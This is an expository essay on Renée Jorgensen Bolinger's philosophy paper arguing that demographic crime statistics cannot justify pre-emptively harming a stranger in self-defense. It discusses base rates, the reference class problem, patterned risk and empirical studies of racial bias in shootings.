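# Renée Jorgensen Bolinger on demographic statistics in defensive decisions

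## The argument from crime statistics and how likely a threat must be

*Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (2019) is a paper in moral philosophy by Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. It considers a person who must decide, before she can be sure, whether a stranger is about to attack her. Bolinger asks whether crime statistics about the stranger's race, sex or age can help to justify harming him first, and she concludes that they cannot. The journal *Synthese* published the paper online in 2019 and in print in 2021, in a collection on norms for risk that Bolinger edited with Alan Hájek and Seth Lazar. In the collection's call for papers (Synthese's *CFP*), the editors asked how well the standard theory of rational choice handles moral decisions under imperfect information, and whether risk affects the value of statistics as evidence, for instance in predictive profiling. Bolinger held posts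 at the Australian National University and Princeton when the paper appeared. She now teaches at the University of Michigan under the name Renée Jørgensen, and her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) gives the surname Bolinger only for work before the academic year 2021–22.

The paper considers only a case in which one person, Defender, faces one stranger, Alan. She must either inflict serious injury or death on him or, if he attacks, suffer it herself. She makes a false positive error if she harms Alan when he is no threat, and a false negative error if she holds back and he attacks. Bolinger leaves out police forces, courts and other institutions because the rights at stake between two individuals are better understood. It is hard to say what rights individuals have over how an institution reaches its decisions, and even harder to weigh the risk to a profiled person against everyone else's security.

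### The popular argument

People outside philosophy already argue about the one-to-one case too. When someone shoots a stranger from a group with a high rate of violent crime, and the stranger turns out to have been harmless, the shooter's defenders often cite that rate. They say the mistake was reasonable and nobody should punish, indict, or even blame the shooter. Bolinger calls this the popular argument.

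The argument from crime statistics has a history in American courts. The law professor Jody Armour examined it in his *Stanford Law Review* article *Race Ipsa Loquitur* (1994) and reused parts of the article in his book *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism* (1997). The book opens with an invented case. On a rainy night, a woman is withdrawing money from a bank machine when a young Black man in a trench coat enters the lobby, reaching inside his coat. She pulls a pistol. He thrusts out a billfold and shouts at her not to shoot, but she shoots him, and he dies with his bank card in his hand.

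The law of self-defense protects people who are wrong about the danger, so long as their belief was honest and reasonable. The woman could therefore try to argue that the man's race helped make her belief reasonable. Armour describes three kinds of defendant who might do this. The "reasonable racist" argues that most people share her fear. The "involuntary negrophobe" argues that a past assault left her afraid of all Black people. The "intelligent Bayesian", a label Armour takes from the economist Walter Williams, cites crime statistics. (A Bayesian revises probabilities as evidence comes in.) On the figures Armour used, the arrest rate for robbery was about twelve times as high among Black Americans as among everyone else. Such pleas also occur in real cases. When Bernhard Goetz shot four Black teenagers on the New York subway, after two of them had asked him for five dollars, his lawyer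 called them "savages" and "vultures" in court, and the jury accepted that he had acted in self-defense.

Armour concedes that courts tend to treat a typical belief as a reasonable one, but he denies that they have to. Judge Learned Hand held, in a case about tugboats without safety equipment, that a whole trade can be careless, and a court can still demand better. Armour's reply to the Bayesian, which matters more here, is that whether an act is reasonable depends on both the odds of being wrong and the consequences of being wrong. He will say he knows that his Rottweiler is chained up when the worst outcome is a soiled lawn chair, but on the same evidence he will not say so when his sister wants to let her baby play in the yard.

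### Rights that depend on evidence

Armour asked what a court should excuse, while Bolinger asks about the rights of the man in the lobby. On that question, some respectable ethical theories seem to support the Bayesian more than the law does.

People have strong rights against being killed or injured, so any permission to kill an attacker needs an explanation. The usual explanation is liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a person who is liable to defensive harm has no right against it in the circumstances, cannot complain of it or claim compensation afterwards, and may not fight back. This explanation works well for a murderer with a knife, but less well for a case devised by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In his case, a homeowner hears on the news that a dangerous killer has escaped from the local prison. The killer's identical twin, who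 is innocent and knows nothing of the escape, rings her doorbell to ask for a telephone after his car breaks down nearby. She mistakes him for the killer and raises her shotgun.

Nearly everyone agrees that the homeowner is not to blame if she shoots the twin, but they disagree about whether she wrongs him. On a fact-relative view of rights, which McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend, she does, because he was not an attacker and so kept his right not to be shot, whatever her evidence. On an evidence-relative view, what she owes him depends on her evidence. If it points strongly enough to an attack, she does not violate his rights by shooting him.

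Evidence-relative views come in two main forms. In the expected-value form, which Bolinger illustrates with Michael Zimmerman's work, a person's duty is to choose her morally best prospect, weighing the possible outcomes by how likely her evidence makes them. (Zimmerman's own standard is what a morally conscientious person would most reasonably choose, which is not quite the same as maximizing expected value.) Alan's right against harm is then a right that Defender avoid acts that, on her evidence, are likely to harm him without justification. The other form is based on justified belief. Van der Vossen (2016) holds in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* that Defender may use force if she has justification for believing that Alan is about to violate someone's rights, or has culpably tried to.

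Helen Frowe holds a similar view about permission. She thinks a person may kill in self-defense if she reasonably believes that she is innocent and that the other person will kill her unless she kills first. As Uwe Steinhoff reports in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, her reason is that a theory cannot guide what people do if it gives them different permissions in situations they cannot tell apart. But Frowe applies this only to permission, not to liability. If the belief is false, the other person was never liable, and the defender infringes his rights even though she acts permissibly. This restriction lets Frowe avoid the problem that threatens the other two accounts.

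The trouble is what Bolinger calls the statistics claim. It has three conditions and a conclusion:

- Alan is a member of a group G.
- Defender sets her credence (her degree of confidence, expressed as a probability) that Alan is a violent aggressor equal to the probability that a person is involved in violent crime, given that the person is in G.
- That credence is sufficiently high.
- Then, even if Alan is in fact no aggressor and Defender does not know it, she does not wrong him by harming him pre-emptively in self-defense.

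An excuse would spare Defender blame but still leave Alan wronged, whereas the statistics claim goes further and implies that Alan has no complaint. Some readers will count that against evidence-relative theories and others will welcome it. Bolinger thinks the claim is false, and that if the theories did imply it, we would have strong reason to prefer another account of rights. She aims to show that they do not imply it.

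### The simple objection

The most direct argument from evidence-relative rights to the statistics claim is a short calculation. Suppose Defender has no view about Alan, so her credence that he is an aggressor is 0.5. She then learns that he belongs to G, and that members of G are, for example, 10 to 20% more likely than average to be aggressors in violent crimes. She raises her credence in proportion, to between 0.55 and 0.6. If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, force is the better choice whenever her credence is above 0.5, so Alan has lost his right against it because Defender learned a crime statistic.

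The objection also applies to justified-belief theories, because they too can let a little evidence settle a matter of life and death. Much recent work on knowledge holds that high stakes call for more evidence, which is the idea behind Armour's Rottweiler. One common test says that Defender has enough evidence to believe that Alan is an aggressor only if the act that looks best on her present evidence is the act that would look best if she were certain. But Bolinger points out, following Mark Schroeder and Jeffrey Russell, that this test depends only on how bad the two possible errors are relative to each other. If both are equally catastrophic, the test is as easy to pass as it would be if both were trivial.

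The first of Bolinger's two answers is that 0.5 is an absurd starting credence. Starting there means assuming that every new person one meets is as likely to attack as not, but outside a war zone almost nobody is about to attack. A rational Defender begins with a very low credence, and a modest proportional increase leaves it very low. Armour makes the same point with two drawers of a thousand marbles, one containing a single red marble and the other twelve. A marble drawn from the second drawer is twelve times as likely to be red, but the probability is still only 1.2%. Defender would need a probability above 50%, even if the two errors were equally bad.

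### Doing, allowing and the threshold

Her other answer is that the two errors are not equally bad, even when the injuries are. Defender harms an innocent person if she wrongly shoots Alan, whereas she allows harm to herself if she wrongly holds back. Many theorists of rights think doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing the same harm. The standard evidence is that one may not kill an innocent person even to save five others, which suggests that killing is at least several times as hard to justify as letting die.

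A formula shows what this does to the odds. Bolinger does not give one, but it follows from the structure she describes. Let *p* be Defender's credence that Alan is about to attack. Count the badness of suffering the attack as 1 and the badness of wrongly harming an innocent person as *k*. To keep things simple, suppose that force always works and that harming a real attacker costs nothing morally. If Defender holds back, the expected badness is *p*. If she uses force, it is (1 − *p*) × *k*, since she does wrong only if Alan is innocent. Force is the better prospect when

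*p* > (1 − *p*) × *k*, which is the same as *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

With *k* = 1 the threshold is 50%, as the simple objection assumes. With *k* = 2 it is 67%, and with *k* = 5 it is 83%. The value of 5 is not Bolinger's but an illustration suggested by the five lives in the standard case. She says the risk to Alan outweighs the risk to Defender until Alan is several times more likely to be an aggressor than not. The formula expresses the same idea, since at 83% an attack is five times as likely as no attack. Even from the absurd starting credence of 0.5, members of G would have to be two-thirds more likely than average to be aggressors for Defender's credence to reach 83%.

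Someone who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm will set *k* at 1 and will not be persuaded by this argument. But the low starting credence is enough to defeat the simple objection without that distinction.

A more interesting reply accepts the distinction but denies that it binds Defender. Saving a stranger may matter less than not killing one, but Defender is saving herself. Jonathan Quong, who supervised Bolinger's dissertation, has argued that a person cannot be morally required to give up her life for one other person when she rightfully has the means to save herself. Philosophers call this kind of permission to favor oneself an agent-relative prerogative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its defenders have to explain its limits, since on the face of it a starving person might use it to justify eating a baby.

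Bolinger doubts that the idea carries over to decisions under risk, because requiring someone to run some risk of death is different from requiring her to let herself be killed. She imagines a villain who locks Defender in a room with Alan and announces that, if both are alive in five minutes, he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will kill Defender; if it lands tails, he will let them both go. Killing Alan would spare Defender the toss. Bolinger says that Defender surely may not kill him to escape a 50% risk, and that the verdict hardly changes if she is 0.6 confident that Alan culpably arranged the situation.

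The case is persuasive, but it supports a threshold only slightly above 50%. In the first version, Defender would commit a certain wrong to avoid a 50% chance of death, and the expected harm outweighs the benefit even at *k* = 1. In the version with the 0.6, she would accept a 40% chance of killing an innocent man to avoid a 50% chance of dying, which *k* = 1 favors. Anyone who still thinks she may not kill him must give the wrongful killing at least 1.25 times the weight of her own death, which puts the threshold at about 56% or higher. Whether it rises as far as 83% depends on how strong the asymmetry between doing and allowing is, and on how much the prerogative offsets it. If *k* is 5 and Defender may count her own life double, the effective ratio is 2.5 and the threshold drops to 71%. To bring it back to 50%, she would have to count her life at five times Alan's, and Bolinger finds it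 hard to believe that any prerogative would let her count it even several times as much.

### A statistic that tips the balance

According to these answers, no statistic about age, race or sex is sufficient by itself. The objection can be revised in two ways. One is to find a group defined so narrowly or artificially that most of its members are violent, which raises the question of what we can infer about Alan from his membership in it. The other is to require less of the statistic.

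Suppose that Defender has plenty of other evidence. Alan has followed her for several streets, he has ignored her when she called out, and his hand is in his jacket. Together, these facts make it 82% likely that he is a threat, just short of the threshold when *k* is 5. If his membership in G adds even two percentage points, the probability rises to 84%, and an evidence-relative theory seems to imply that she may shoot. A low base rate doesn't avoid this result, because the other evidence has already overcome it. The asymmetry between doing and allowing doesn't avoid it either, because the threshold already includes it.

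Bolinger takes this version much more seriously. The statistic alone never justifies harming anyone, but it exposes everyone in G to a danger that other people do not face. A second stranger who is not in G might follow Defender down the same streets, ignore the same call and put his hand in the same kind of jacket. Defender's confidence that this stranger is a threat would stay at 82%, and the stranger would keep his right not to be shot.

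## Does the statistic say anything about this stranger?

The step from 82% to 84% treats a figure about everyone in G as evidence about Alan. One quick way to block this step is to hold that group statistics are never good enough evidence of what one member has done or will do. Several philosophers defend views of this kind, but Bolinger does not rely on them, because a statistic too weak to support a belief may still be strong enough to tip a decision.

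### Statistics as a basis for belief

Those views grew out of a puzzle about trials. Bolinger gives a standard example in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*. A hundred prisoners are in a yard when ninety-five of them attack a guard. The other five stand against a wall, but the security film is too grainy to identify anyone. Alex was in the yard, so he is 95% likely to be guilty. In another version, one prisoner attacks, and an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time names Alex. Convicting him seems acceptable on the eyewitness's word but not on the statistic, even though the statistic makes his guilt more probable.

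Theorists disagree about what the head count lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson looked for a causal connection between the crime and the evidence. An attack by Alex would cause the witness to name him, but it did not cause him to be in the yard. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask whether the evidence would still exist if Alex were innocent. He would still have been in the yard, but the witness would probably not have named him. Martin Smith asks whether Alex's innocence would need explaining. If the witness is wrong, something must have misled her, but Alex being one of the five would need no explanation. Sarah Moss thinks proof requires knowledge, and nobody can know that Alex attacked the guard without ruling out that he stood by the wall.

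On any of these views, a Defender who has only a crime statistic lacks justification for believing that Alan is an aggressor, though even this limited result is open to dispute. Silva's *Legal Standards of Proof* discusses Michael Blome-Tillmann's counterexample to Smith's account. A thousand people attend a bullfight, only 300 have paid, and activists against bullfighting say they organized the gatecrashing. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, was in the crowd. More than 80% of people his age disapprove of bullfighting, as do more than 80% of people with his academic background. His presence seems to need more explaining if he bought a ticket than if he came to protest. The case against him is purely statistical, yet it appears to pass Smith's test. Silva accepts that purely statistical evidence can do so and attributes this to what we know about people's dispositions to pursue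 certain goals.

The larger difficulty is that Defender doesn't need the belief. An expected-value theory needs only her credence, which statistics can affect. In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre agree that it is absurd to resent a colleague for speaking ill of you when your only evidence is that nearly everyone in the office speaks ill of everyone else. But they point out that someone who knows only the odds of a lottery can rightly be surprised when her ticket wins. Given the odds, she reasonably expected it to lose, even if she never knew that it would.

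*United States v. Vue* (1994) illustrates how much a statistic might add to other evidence. Two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis faced drug charges after someone sent a package containing drugs to their address. People of Hmong ancestry were 6% of the city's population but figured in 95% of its smuggling cases. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) calculate that, if those figures are taken at face value, learning that a suspect is Hmong multiplies the odds of guilt by about fifteen. If the package alone made guilt 50% likely, the brothers' ancestry would raise the probability above 90%. Di Bello and colleagues reject this calculation. But a ban on believing things from statistics alone gives no reason to reject it, because the calculation also relies on the package, which is not a statistic.

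### Must a rational person use the figures?

Bolinger therefore needs to show that a demographic statistic should have little or no effect even on Defender's credence. She expects disbelief, since ignoring a heavily skewed statistic looks irrational. Tamar Gendler reasoned this way in 2011 and reached what she called "the sad conclusion" that nobody can be both rational and fair as long as crime rates differ between racial groups.

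Babic and Johnson King (2019), in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, reply that rationality leaves more freedom than Gendler supposes. In their model, a person's initial opinion works like a stock of imagined observations, to which she adds the real ones. Suppose a survey of 500 women who work at universities finds that 30% are faculty and the rest are administrative assistants. Someone who starts with one imagined observation of each kind will think that a new neighbor with a university job is about 30% likely to be faculty, while someone who starts with 500 of each will put it at 43%. Both obey the rules of probability, and Babic and Johnson King think the moral costs of error can properly influence a person's initial opinion.

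But that freedom shrinks as the data grow, and national crime figures cover millions of people, so only an extraordinarily strong starting opinion would outweigh them. Bolinger takes a different approach, which lets her accept that a figure about a group is accurate and still ask whether it applies to Alan.

### Choosing the group

Alan belongs to countless groups, and their rates of violence vary widely. Bolinger imagines a group made up of 99 murderous assassins and you. A member picked at random is 99% likely to be murderous, but being in the group makes you no more dangerous. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem. Before Defender can use a group's rate to estimate the chance that Alan is an aggressor, she needs a reason to prefer that group over the others.

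For physical things, knowledge of causes often provides the reason. A doctor who wants to know whether a growth is cancerous compares it with growths of similar shape and color, not with other growths discovered on a Tuesday, because cancer affects shape and color. Choices are harder to predict in this way. Bolinger allows three grounds for thinking that membership of a group predicts a choice:

- The group is biological, and the trait that defines it makes the choice hard to resist. Some aggressive species of reptile are like this.
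- People select themselves into the group, and the disposition that leads them to join also inclines them toward the choice.
- The group is part of its members' identity and puts pressure on them to choose as other members do.

A violent gang often qualifies on both of the last two grounds, but race qualifies on none of them. The ordinary idea of race does not match any biological kind, and even if it did, one would still need evidence that the inherited traits cause violence. People do not choose their race, so violent people cannot gather in one by joining it. People can feel pressure to follow customs tied to their racial identity, but that would matter here only if violent aggression were part of the identity. Bolinger thinks the case for gender is stronger, because some societies teach certain forms of aggression as masculine.

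Enoch and Spectre doubt that choice is what makes such inferences troubling. They imagine statistics showing that children of Asian descent are better at mathematics. Believing that a particular child is good at mathematics on that basis alone seems wrong in the same way, even though being good at mathematics is not a choice. Bolinger can accept the example because her demand for a relevant group applies to growths as much as to people, and choice only makes that demand harder to meet.

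Her list of grounds is more vulnerable to the objection that one trait can predict another without meeting any of her three conditions. A falling barometer predicts rain without causing it, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, if poverty leads to violence and is more common in one racial group, race will be correlated with violence even though it fails all three conditions. The best reply on her behalf is that poverty, not race, is then the relevant class, and that figures for the wider group can badly mislead about people in the narrower one. Bolinger gives the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments women did better than men, but their overall rate was lower because more of them had applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. An applicant who relied on the university-wide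 figures would have misjudged the effect of her sex. Still, Defender usually cannot see whether Alan is poor, and a crude indicator may be the best she has. The reply shows that she should distrust the racial figure, but it doesn't show that the figure carries no information.

The legal scholar Peter Tillers objected more broadly to attempts to exclude statistics from court. He argued that people cannot avoid judging one another by signs they did not choose to give, and that refusing to do so on moral grounds is wishful thinking. Bolinger answers that caution also has a purely evidential basis, because credences drawn from group figures are fragile. If the court learns that Alex is a pacifist, and that only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults, it can no longer rely on the 95%. This fragility is a good reason for a court to keep a question open, but it matters less for Defender, who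 has no time to learn more about Alan and whose credence of 84%, though fragile, is still above the threshold when she has to act.

### How rare violence is

Sex is the most favorable case for the statistics claim, since Bolinger allows that it may be relevant and men committed about 80% of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But that figure is the probability that a violent offender is a man, and Defender needs the probability that a man is a violent offender. To estimate it, Bolinger assumes that a different person committed each recorded crime. On that assumption, 954,570 of the country's 158,138,060 men were violent offenders that year, or about 0.6%. She concludes that learning that Alan is male should not raise Defender's credence by more than about 0.006.

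The figure has fallen since. There were about 1.12 million violent crimes in 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*, and the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* covers a population of 341,784,857. If men still make up 49% of the population and commit 80% of violent crime, as in 2015, there were about 168 million men, and they committed roughly 890,000 of these crimes, a number equal to 0.53% of men. Police figures omit unreported crimes, but even twice as many offenders would be about 1% of men.

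As before, a low base rate does not answer the revised objection. Bolinger does not work out how much the statistic could add there, but this can be calculated from her figures. For men and women together, the yearly figure in 2015 was about 0.37%. Learning that a stranger is male raises it to 0.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If the statistic is independent of Defender's other evidence, it multiplies her odds by the same amount, whatever they were before.

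Suppose Alan's behavior makes an attack 80% likely, slightly less than before, so the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.6 gives 6.4 to 1, or about 86.5%, which is above the 83% threshold. His being a man adds six and a half percentage points here, compared with less than a quarter of a point for a stranger she knows nothing about. The fall in crime since 2015 doesn't change this result, because the multiplier depends on men's share of violence and their share of the population, not on the amount of violence.

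Bolinger also suggests that when a woman walking alone sees that the person behind her is a man, she gains no evidence of danger and only misses the reassurance that seeing a woman or a child would have given her. But if seeing a woman would lower her credence that she is in danger, seeing a man must raise it, because her earlier credence was an average over the two possibilities. On the 2015 figures, 0.37% is the average of about 0.6% for men and 0.15% for women. Bolinger's description works only if the woman had already assumed that the person was a man, and so learned nothing new about his sex.

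### Counting the same evidence twice

That exception points to a more general problem with the jump to 86.5%. Bolinger illustrates it with a fleet of nine minivans and one motorcycle, in which 90% of the vehicles are very safe. That figure reflects only the minivans, so once you know you are looking at the motorcycle, it gives you no reason to think this motorcycle is safer than most motorcycles.

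Defender may make the same mistake with the multiplier of 1.6. It compares violent offenders, about 80% of whom are men, with the general population, about half of whom are men. But Alan's behavior already sets him apart from the general population. She needs to compare attackers who behave as he does with harmless people who behave as he does, and many of those harmless people may also be men. If men are 80% of the attackers and 75% of the harmless people, the multiplier is only 1.07, and her credence rises from 80% to 81%. To reach the threshold, she needs a multiplier of at least 1.25, so men can be no more than 64% of the harmless people.

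The 75% is invented, and the true figure could be lower. Men may also commit more than 80% of attacks of this kind, which would raise the multiplier again. Bolinger says that careful statistical analysis can separate what a group statistic adds from what the other evidence already includes, but that someone deciding on the spot is unlikely to manage it. Bolinger thinks the statistic probably adds nothing here, since Defender has already considered Alan's clothes, his walk, the hour and the place.

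That goes a little too far. When two pieces of evidence overlap, the second usually adds less but still adds something, and not knowing the right multiplier does not show that it is 1. Bolinger's point is stronger as a claim about justification. If Defender has no reason to think the statistic contains anything she has not already counted, she is not justified in adding it.

### A crime at some time and an attack now

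The statistics people cite in these arguments usually describe arrests for violence, but Defender wants to know whether Alan is about to attack her. Fox News reports nearly 414,000 arrests for violent crimes in the FBI's data for 2025, fewer than four for every ten such crimes. Arrests also depend partly on where the police look, so a difference in arrest rates between two groups may exaggerate the difference in violence. Even a man with a violent past is peaceful most of the time. Bolinger observes that the vast majority of a ruthless hitman's dealings with other people are not attacks.

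The base rate is far lower for a single encounter than for a whole year. If each of the 0.6% attacks one person in a year and comes across a thousand strangers, the chance that an encounter with a random man will turn violent is about six in a million. But the corresponding figure for women shrinks too, so the multiplier can stay at 1.6. The mismatch between a year and an encounter matters to the revised objection only if men's share of the crimes in the statistics differs from their share of attacks like the one Defender fears.

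Di Bello and colleagues argue that we should expect such differences. A profile may support the generic hypothesis that someone commits crimes of a certain type, but not the specific hypothesis that that person committed this crime. They imagine four equally common kinds of burglary. In wealthy areas, people with earlier convictions commit 40% of daytime burglaries and 70% of nighttime ones. In poor areas, they commit 90% and 95%. The average is 74%. If 1% of the population has such a conviction, then based on the average, a conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 74. For a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, the right multiplier is 40. An investigator who knows only the average does not know which multiplier to use. Di Bello and colleagues compare her to a juror who hears an eyewitness without learning how far away the witness stood or whether it was dark.

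The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Di Bello and colleagues draw, since a multiplier of 40 is still very strong evidence. They also make a mistake when they combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the facts of a case make it 50% likely that a man committed a particular burglary, and we then learn for certain that he has committed some burglary. This must raise the probability that he committed this one, though Di Bello and colleagues say it is unclear how it could. If he is guilty of this burglary, he has necessarily committed a burglary, whereas few people who are innocent of it have committed one. If 1% of them have, the probability of guilt rises to 99%.

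Their distinction between a precaution and an accusation is more useful here. Someone who becomes more alert when entering a high-crime area is taking a precaution. Someone who has just been robbed and seizes a bystander because of his ethnicity accuses him of a particular crime without evidence connecting him to it. Defender takes a precaution if she crosses the road. If she shoots Alan, she treats him as responsible for a particular attack, and a national average is poor evidence for that.

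Defender's position differs somewhat from the robbery victim's. The victim knows that a crime has happened and wants to know who did it, while Defender wants to know whether one is about to happen. A man who is more prone to violence in general is usually more likely to attack on any given night. A study of street attacks in her city could give her a multiplier she was entitled to use, if it separated the effect of a man's sex from the effects of the hour, the place and his behavior. If the multiplier were 1.25 or more, she would reach the threshold, and any objection to her shooting Alan would have to be moral.

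## What relying on the statistic costs the people it describes

Suppose Defender has such a study, and Alan's sex properly raises her credence from 80% to 86.5%. Bolinger still thinks she may not shoot him, because using the statistic harms people in G in a way that the calculation doesn't yet include, and because a man's sex is the wrong kind of fact to deprive him of a right.

### Patterned risk

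Alan cannot avoid showing his sex, race and build in public. If many people treat those traits as signs of danger, Bolinger argues, he is more likely than others to be mistaken for a threat in a hotel, at a grocery store, on a campus or while hailing a cab. The people who misjudge him don't know one another, but they use the same rule of thumb, so they repeatedly misjudge the same men.

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger (2018) finds the same structure in a legal puzzle about buses. One company owns 90% of a town's buses. If courts assigned liability for unexplained accidents by market share, that company would pay for all of them, including those its rival caused. Relying on an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time would lead to more mistakes, but they would not all count against the same company.

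People can mostly ignore a rare, random risk, but they have to plan around one they face everywhere. Bolinger mentions people who avoid the police and the courts, or who change how they dress and carry themselves to look harmless. She counts these sacrifices as part of the wrong. She also says that Defender contributes to this wrong even if Alan really is an attacker, because Defender's rule of thumb also endangers the innocent members of G.

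### Whether the cost cancels the gain

Relying on a weak statistic hardly raises Defender's credence or endangers anyone, but a stronger statistic increases both the credence and the danger. Bolinger therefore expects the added wrong to match or outweigh whatever the statistic adds to the case for force.

The running example confirms that as the statistic gets stronger, more ambiguous behavior can get an innocent man killed. If Defender ignores Alan's sex, his behavior must make an attack 83% likely before she may shoot. With a multiplier of 1.6, behavior that makes an attack 76% likely is enough, and with a multiplier of 3, 62.5% is enough.

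Whether the cost is large enough is harder to say. At 86.5%, with *k* at 5, holding back has an expected badness of 0.865 and shooting has one of 0.675 (0.135 × 5), a difference of about 0.19. Shooting therefore becomes the worse prospect if relying on the statistic adds a cost of more than 0.19 times the harm of the attack. If the attack would kill Defender, using the statistic once would have to be nearly a fifth as bad as a death. This figure counts the cost whether or not Alan is an attacker. If the cost counted only when he was innocent, it would have to exceed 1.4 times the harm of the attack.

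Bolinger argues that the cost is serious, but she does not measure it. The cost and the case for shooting would also have to rise at similar rates to cancel in general. Each percentage point of credence adds 0.06 to the case for shooting when *k* is 5, and she does not show that the cost rises as fast. She also cannot count the danger to Alan as part of this cost, since *k* already covers the wrong of shooting him if he is innocent. The extra cost has to come from the burden on other people in G, or from something worse about harming a man because of the group he belongs to.

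### One defender's share

Defender's decision adds very little to a burden that many other decisions create. If she is responsible only for her own share, the extra burden is probably far below 0.19.

Bolinger's 2018 article gives a reason to think that a person who relies on the statistic is responsible for more than the harm she does alone. Bolinger borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current running through a thousand victims. No torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Bolinger concludes that a person has a stronger reason not to join in when she knows many others are doing the same thing, however small her own contribution. This reason does not apply to a rule of thumb that nobody else uses.

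In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen defends a similar principle for police profiling. He admits that the principle is controversial, because some philosophers doubt that many acts can do harm together if none of them makes a difference alone.

Even if the principle is right, it may not be strong enough here, because Bolinger developed it for a case with much lower stakes. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other Black men in the building were attendants, so her guess was a likely one. A single slight of this kind is minor, but Bolinger argues that it matters more as part of a pattern that denies Black people standing and opportunity. The harm of that pattern had to outweigh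 only a slightly longer wait for a coat, whereas Defender faces a substantial chance of death.

Mogensen thinks profiling Black Americans is especially wrong because it is part of their oppression as a group, and he sees no comparable series of injustices against men as men. On his view, then, the added wrong is smallest for sex, where the statistic is most useful to Defender, and greatest for race, where Bolinger's evidential objections are already strong. Bolinger's own account also covers men, since it requires only a visible trait and a popular rule of thumb, but it gives no reason to think the burden on them is as heavy.

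### Evidence that the mistakes follow a pattern

Psychologists have used a video game to test for racial patterns in such mistakes. In *The Police Officer’s Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues showed players Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects. Players had to shoot the armed men and spare the others. White players were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. When players had less time, the difference appeared in their mistakes instead of their speed. They shot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, and failed to shoot more armed white men than armed Black men, as The Society Pages' *Who Would You Shoot* (2010) reports. Sadler, Correll and colleagues later included more ethnic groups in *The World Is Not Black and White*, and found anti-Black bias in the response times of both police officers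 and students.

The players risked nothing, and the game measured split-second reactions to race rather than the use of crime statistics. Its results support the claim that mistakes vary by race, but not the claim that people who cite statistics are responsible for those mistakes.

Most records of real shootings come from the police, whom Bolinger leaves out of her argument. Page (2023) collects several figures in *Defensive Killing by Police*. In one simulation, 307 officers watched actors turn and reach into their clothing in poor light, and they shot 38% of the unarmed ones. In Philadelphia, 7.3% of police shootings between 2007 and 2013 involved an officer who misread an unarmed person's movement or mistook an object for a weapon. The people shot in these cases were disproportionately Black. The *Washington Post* counted 6,419 fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to early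 July 2021, and 6.4% of the dead were unarmed.

Researchers disagree about how to test such figures for racial disparity. Police kill Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans, relative to population. In 2019 Joseph Cesario and colleagues argued that researchers should instead compare killings with the number of people of each race who commit violent crimes, since they are most likely to face police guns. Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath, in *Racial Disparities in Police Use of Deadly Force Against Unarmed Individuals Persist* (2020), accept this comparison for armed people. Using data for 2015 and 2016, they also find no anti-Black disparity in that group after adjusting for crime.

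Ross and colleagues show that the method goes badly wrong for unarmed people. People who are not committing crimes should be compared with the law-abiding population. Dividing by the number of criminals instead would shrink the disparity to about 0.38 of its true size, so police could kill unarmed, law-abiding Black people at 2.6 times the white rate and the method would show no difference. With the corrected comparison, Ross and colleagues find a strong anti-Black disparity in both years. Their weakest assumption is that everyone who was unarmed when killed was law-abiding. They admit that this is not exactly true, and the disparity would be smaller if many of the dead were committing violent crimes.

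Bolinger's claim that being Black doubles a person's risk of being mistakenly killed by police needs correction. The headline of the 2015 *Guardian* report she cites is about people killed by police, among whom Black people were twice as likely as white people to be unarmed. Since police also kill Black people at a higher rate overall, a Black person is more than twice as likely as a white person to be killed while unarmed, before any adjustment for crime.

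### Facts a person cannot control

Patterned risk matters less if the group is very narrow, because few people belong to it and few defenders will share the rule of thumb. Bolinger gives the example of able-bodied young white men in a particular district. She thinks such a man still keeps his right not to be harmed, because he can't control whether he belongs to the group or how often its other members attack people, and facts he can't control should not decide whether he loses a right.

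People accept some disadvantages based on unchosen traits. Mogensen points out that insurers charge young men more for car insurance and that states use age to decide who may vote. He thinks such practices are slightly unfair but that other considerations can justify them. Bolinger can agree, because losing the right not to be shot is far worse than paying a higher premium.

The bigger difficulty is that the test of control excludes much more than statistics. The escaped killer's twin did not choose his face. If an unchosen fact cannot make a person lose his rights, the homeowner wrongs the twin by shooting him, as fact-relative theories say. Bolinger concedes that if control matters in this way, there is some reason to prefer an alternative to evidence-relative theories.

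This concession weakens her defense of those theories. Their supporters can use her arguments about evidence and cost, but both depend on the numbers. Accepting the test of control would avoid that dependence, but these theories would have to give up their central idea.

### Signals

Alan does control whether he wears the jacket of a violent gang. Bolinger thinks the jacket is evidence of danger and also weakens his complaint if Defender mistakes him for a threat. She compares this to lending a car. You ask whether I need mine on Tuesday, and I say no, although I have a job interview that day. You have some doubts but borrow it anyway. I cannot complain that you should have waited for better evidence, because I told you I didn't need the car.

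In the running example, the jacket raises *p* and lowers *k*. If it lowered *k* from 5 to 3, the threshold would drop from 83% to 75%, and Defender's original 80% would be enough even if the jacket gave her no new evidence of danger.

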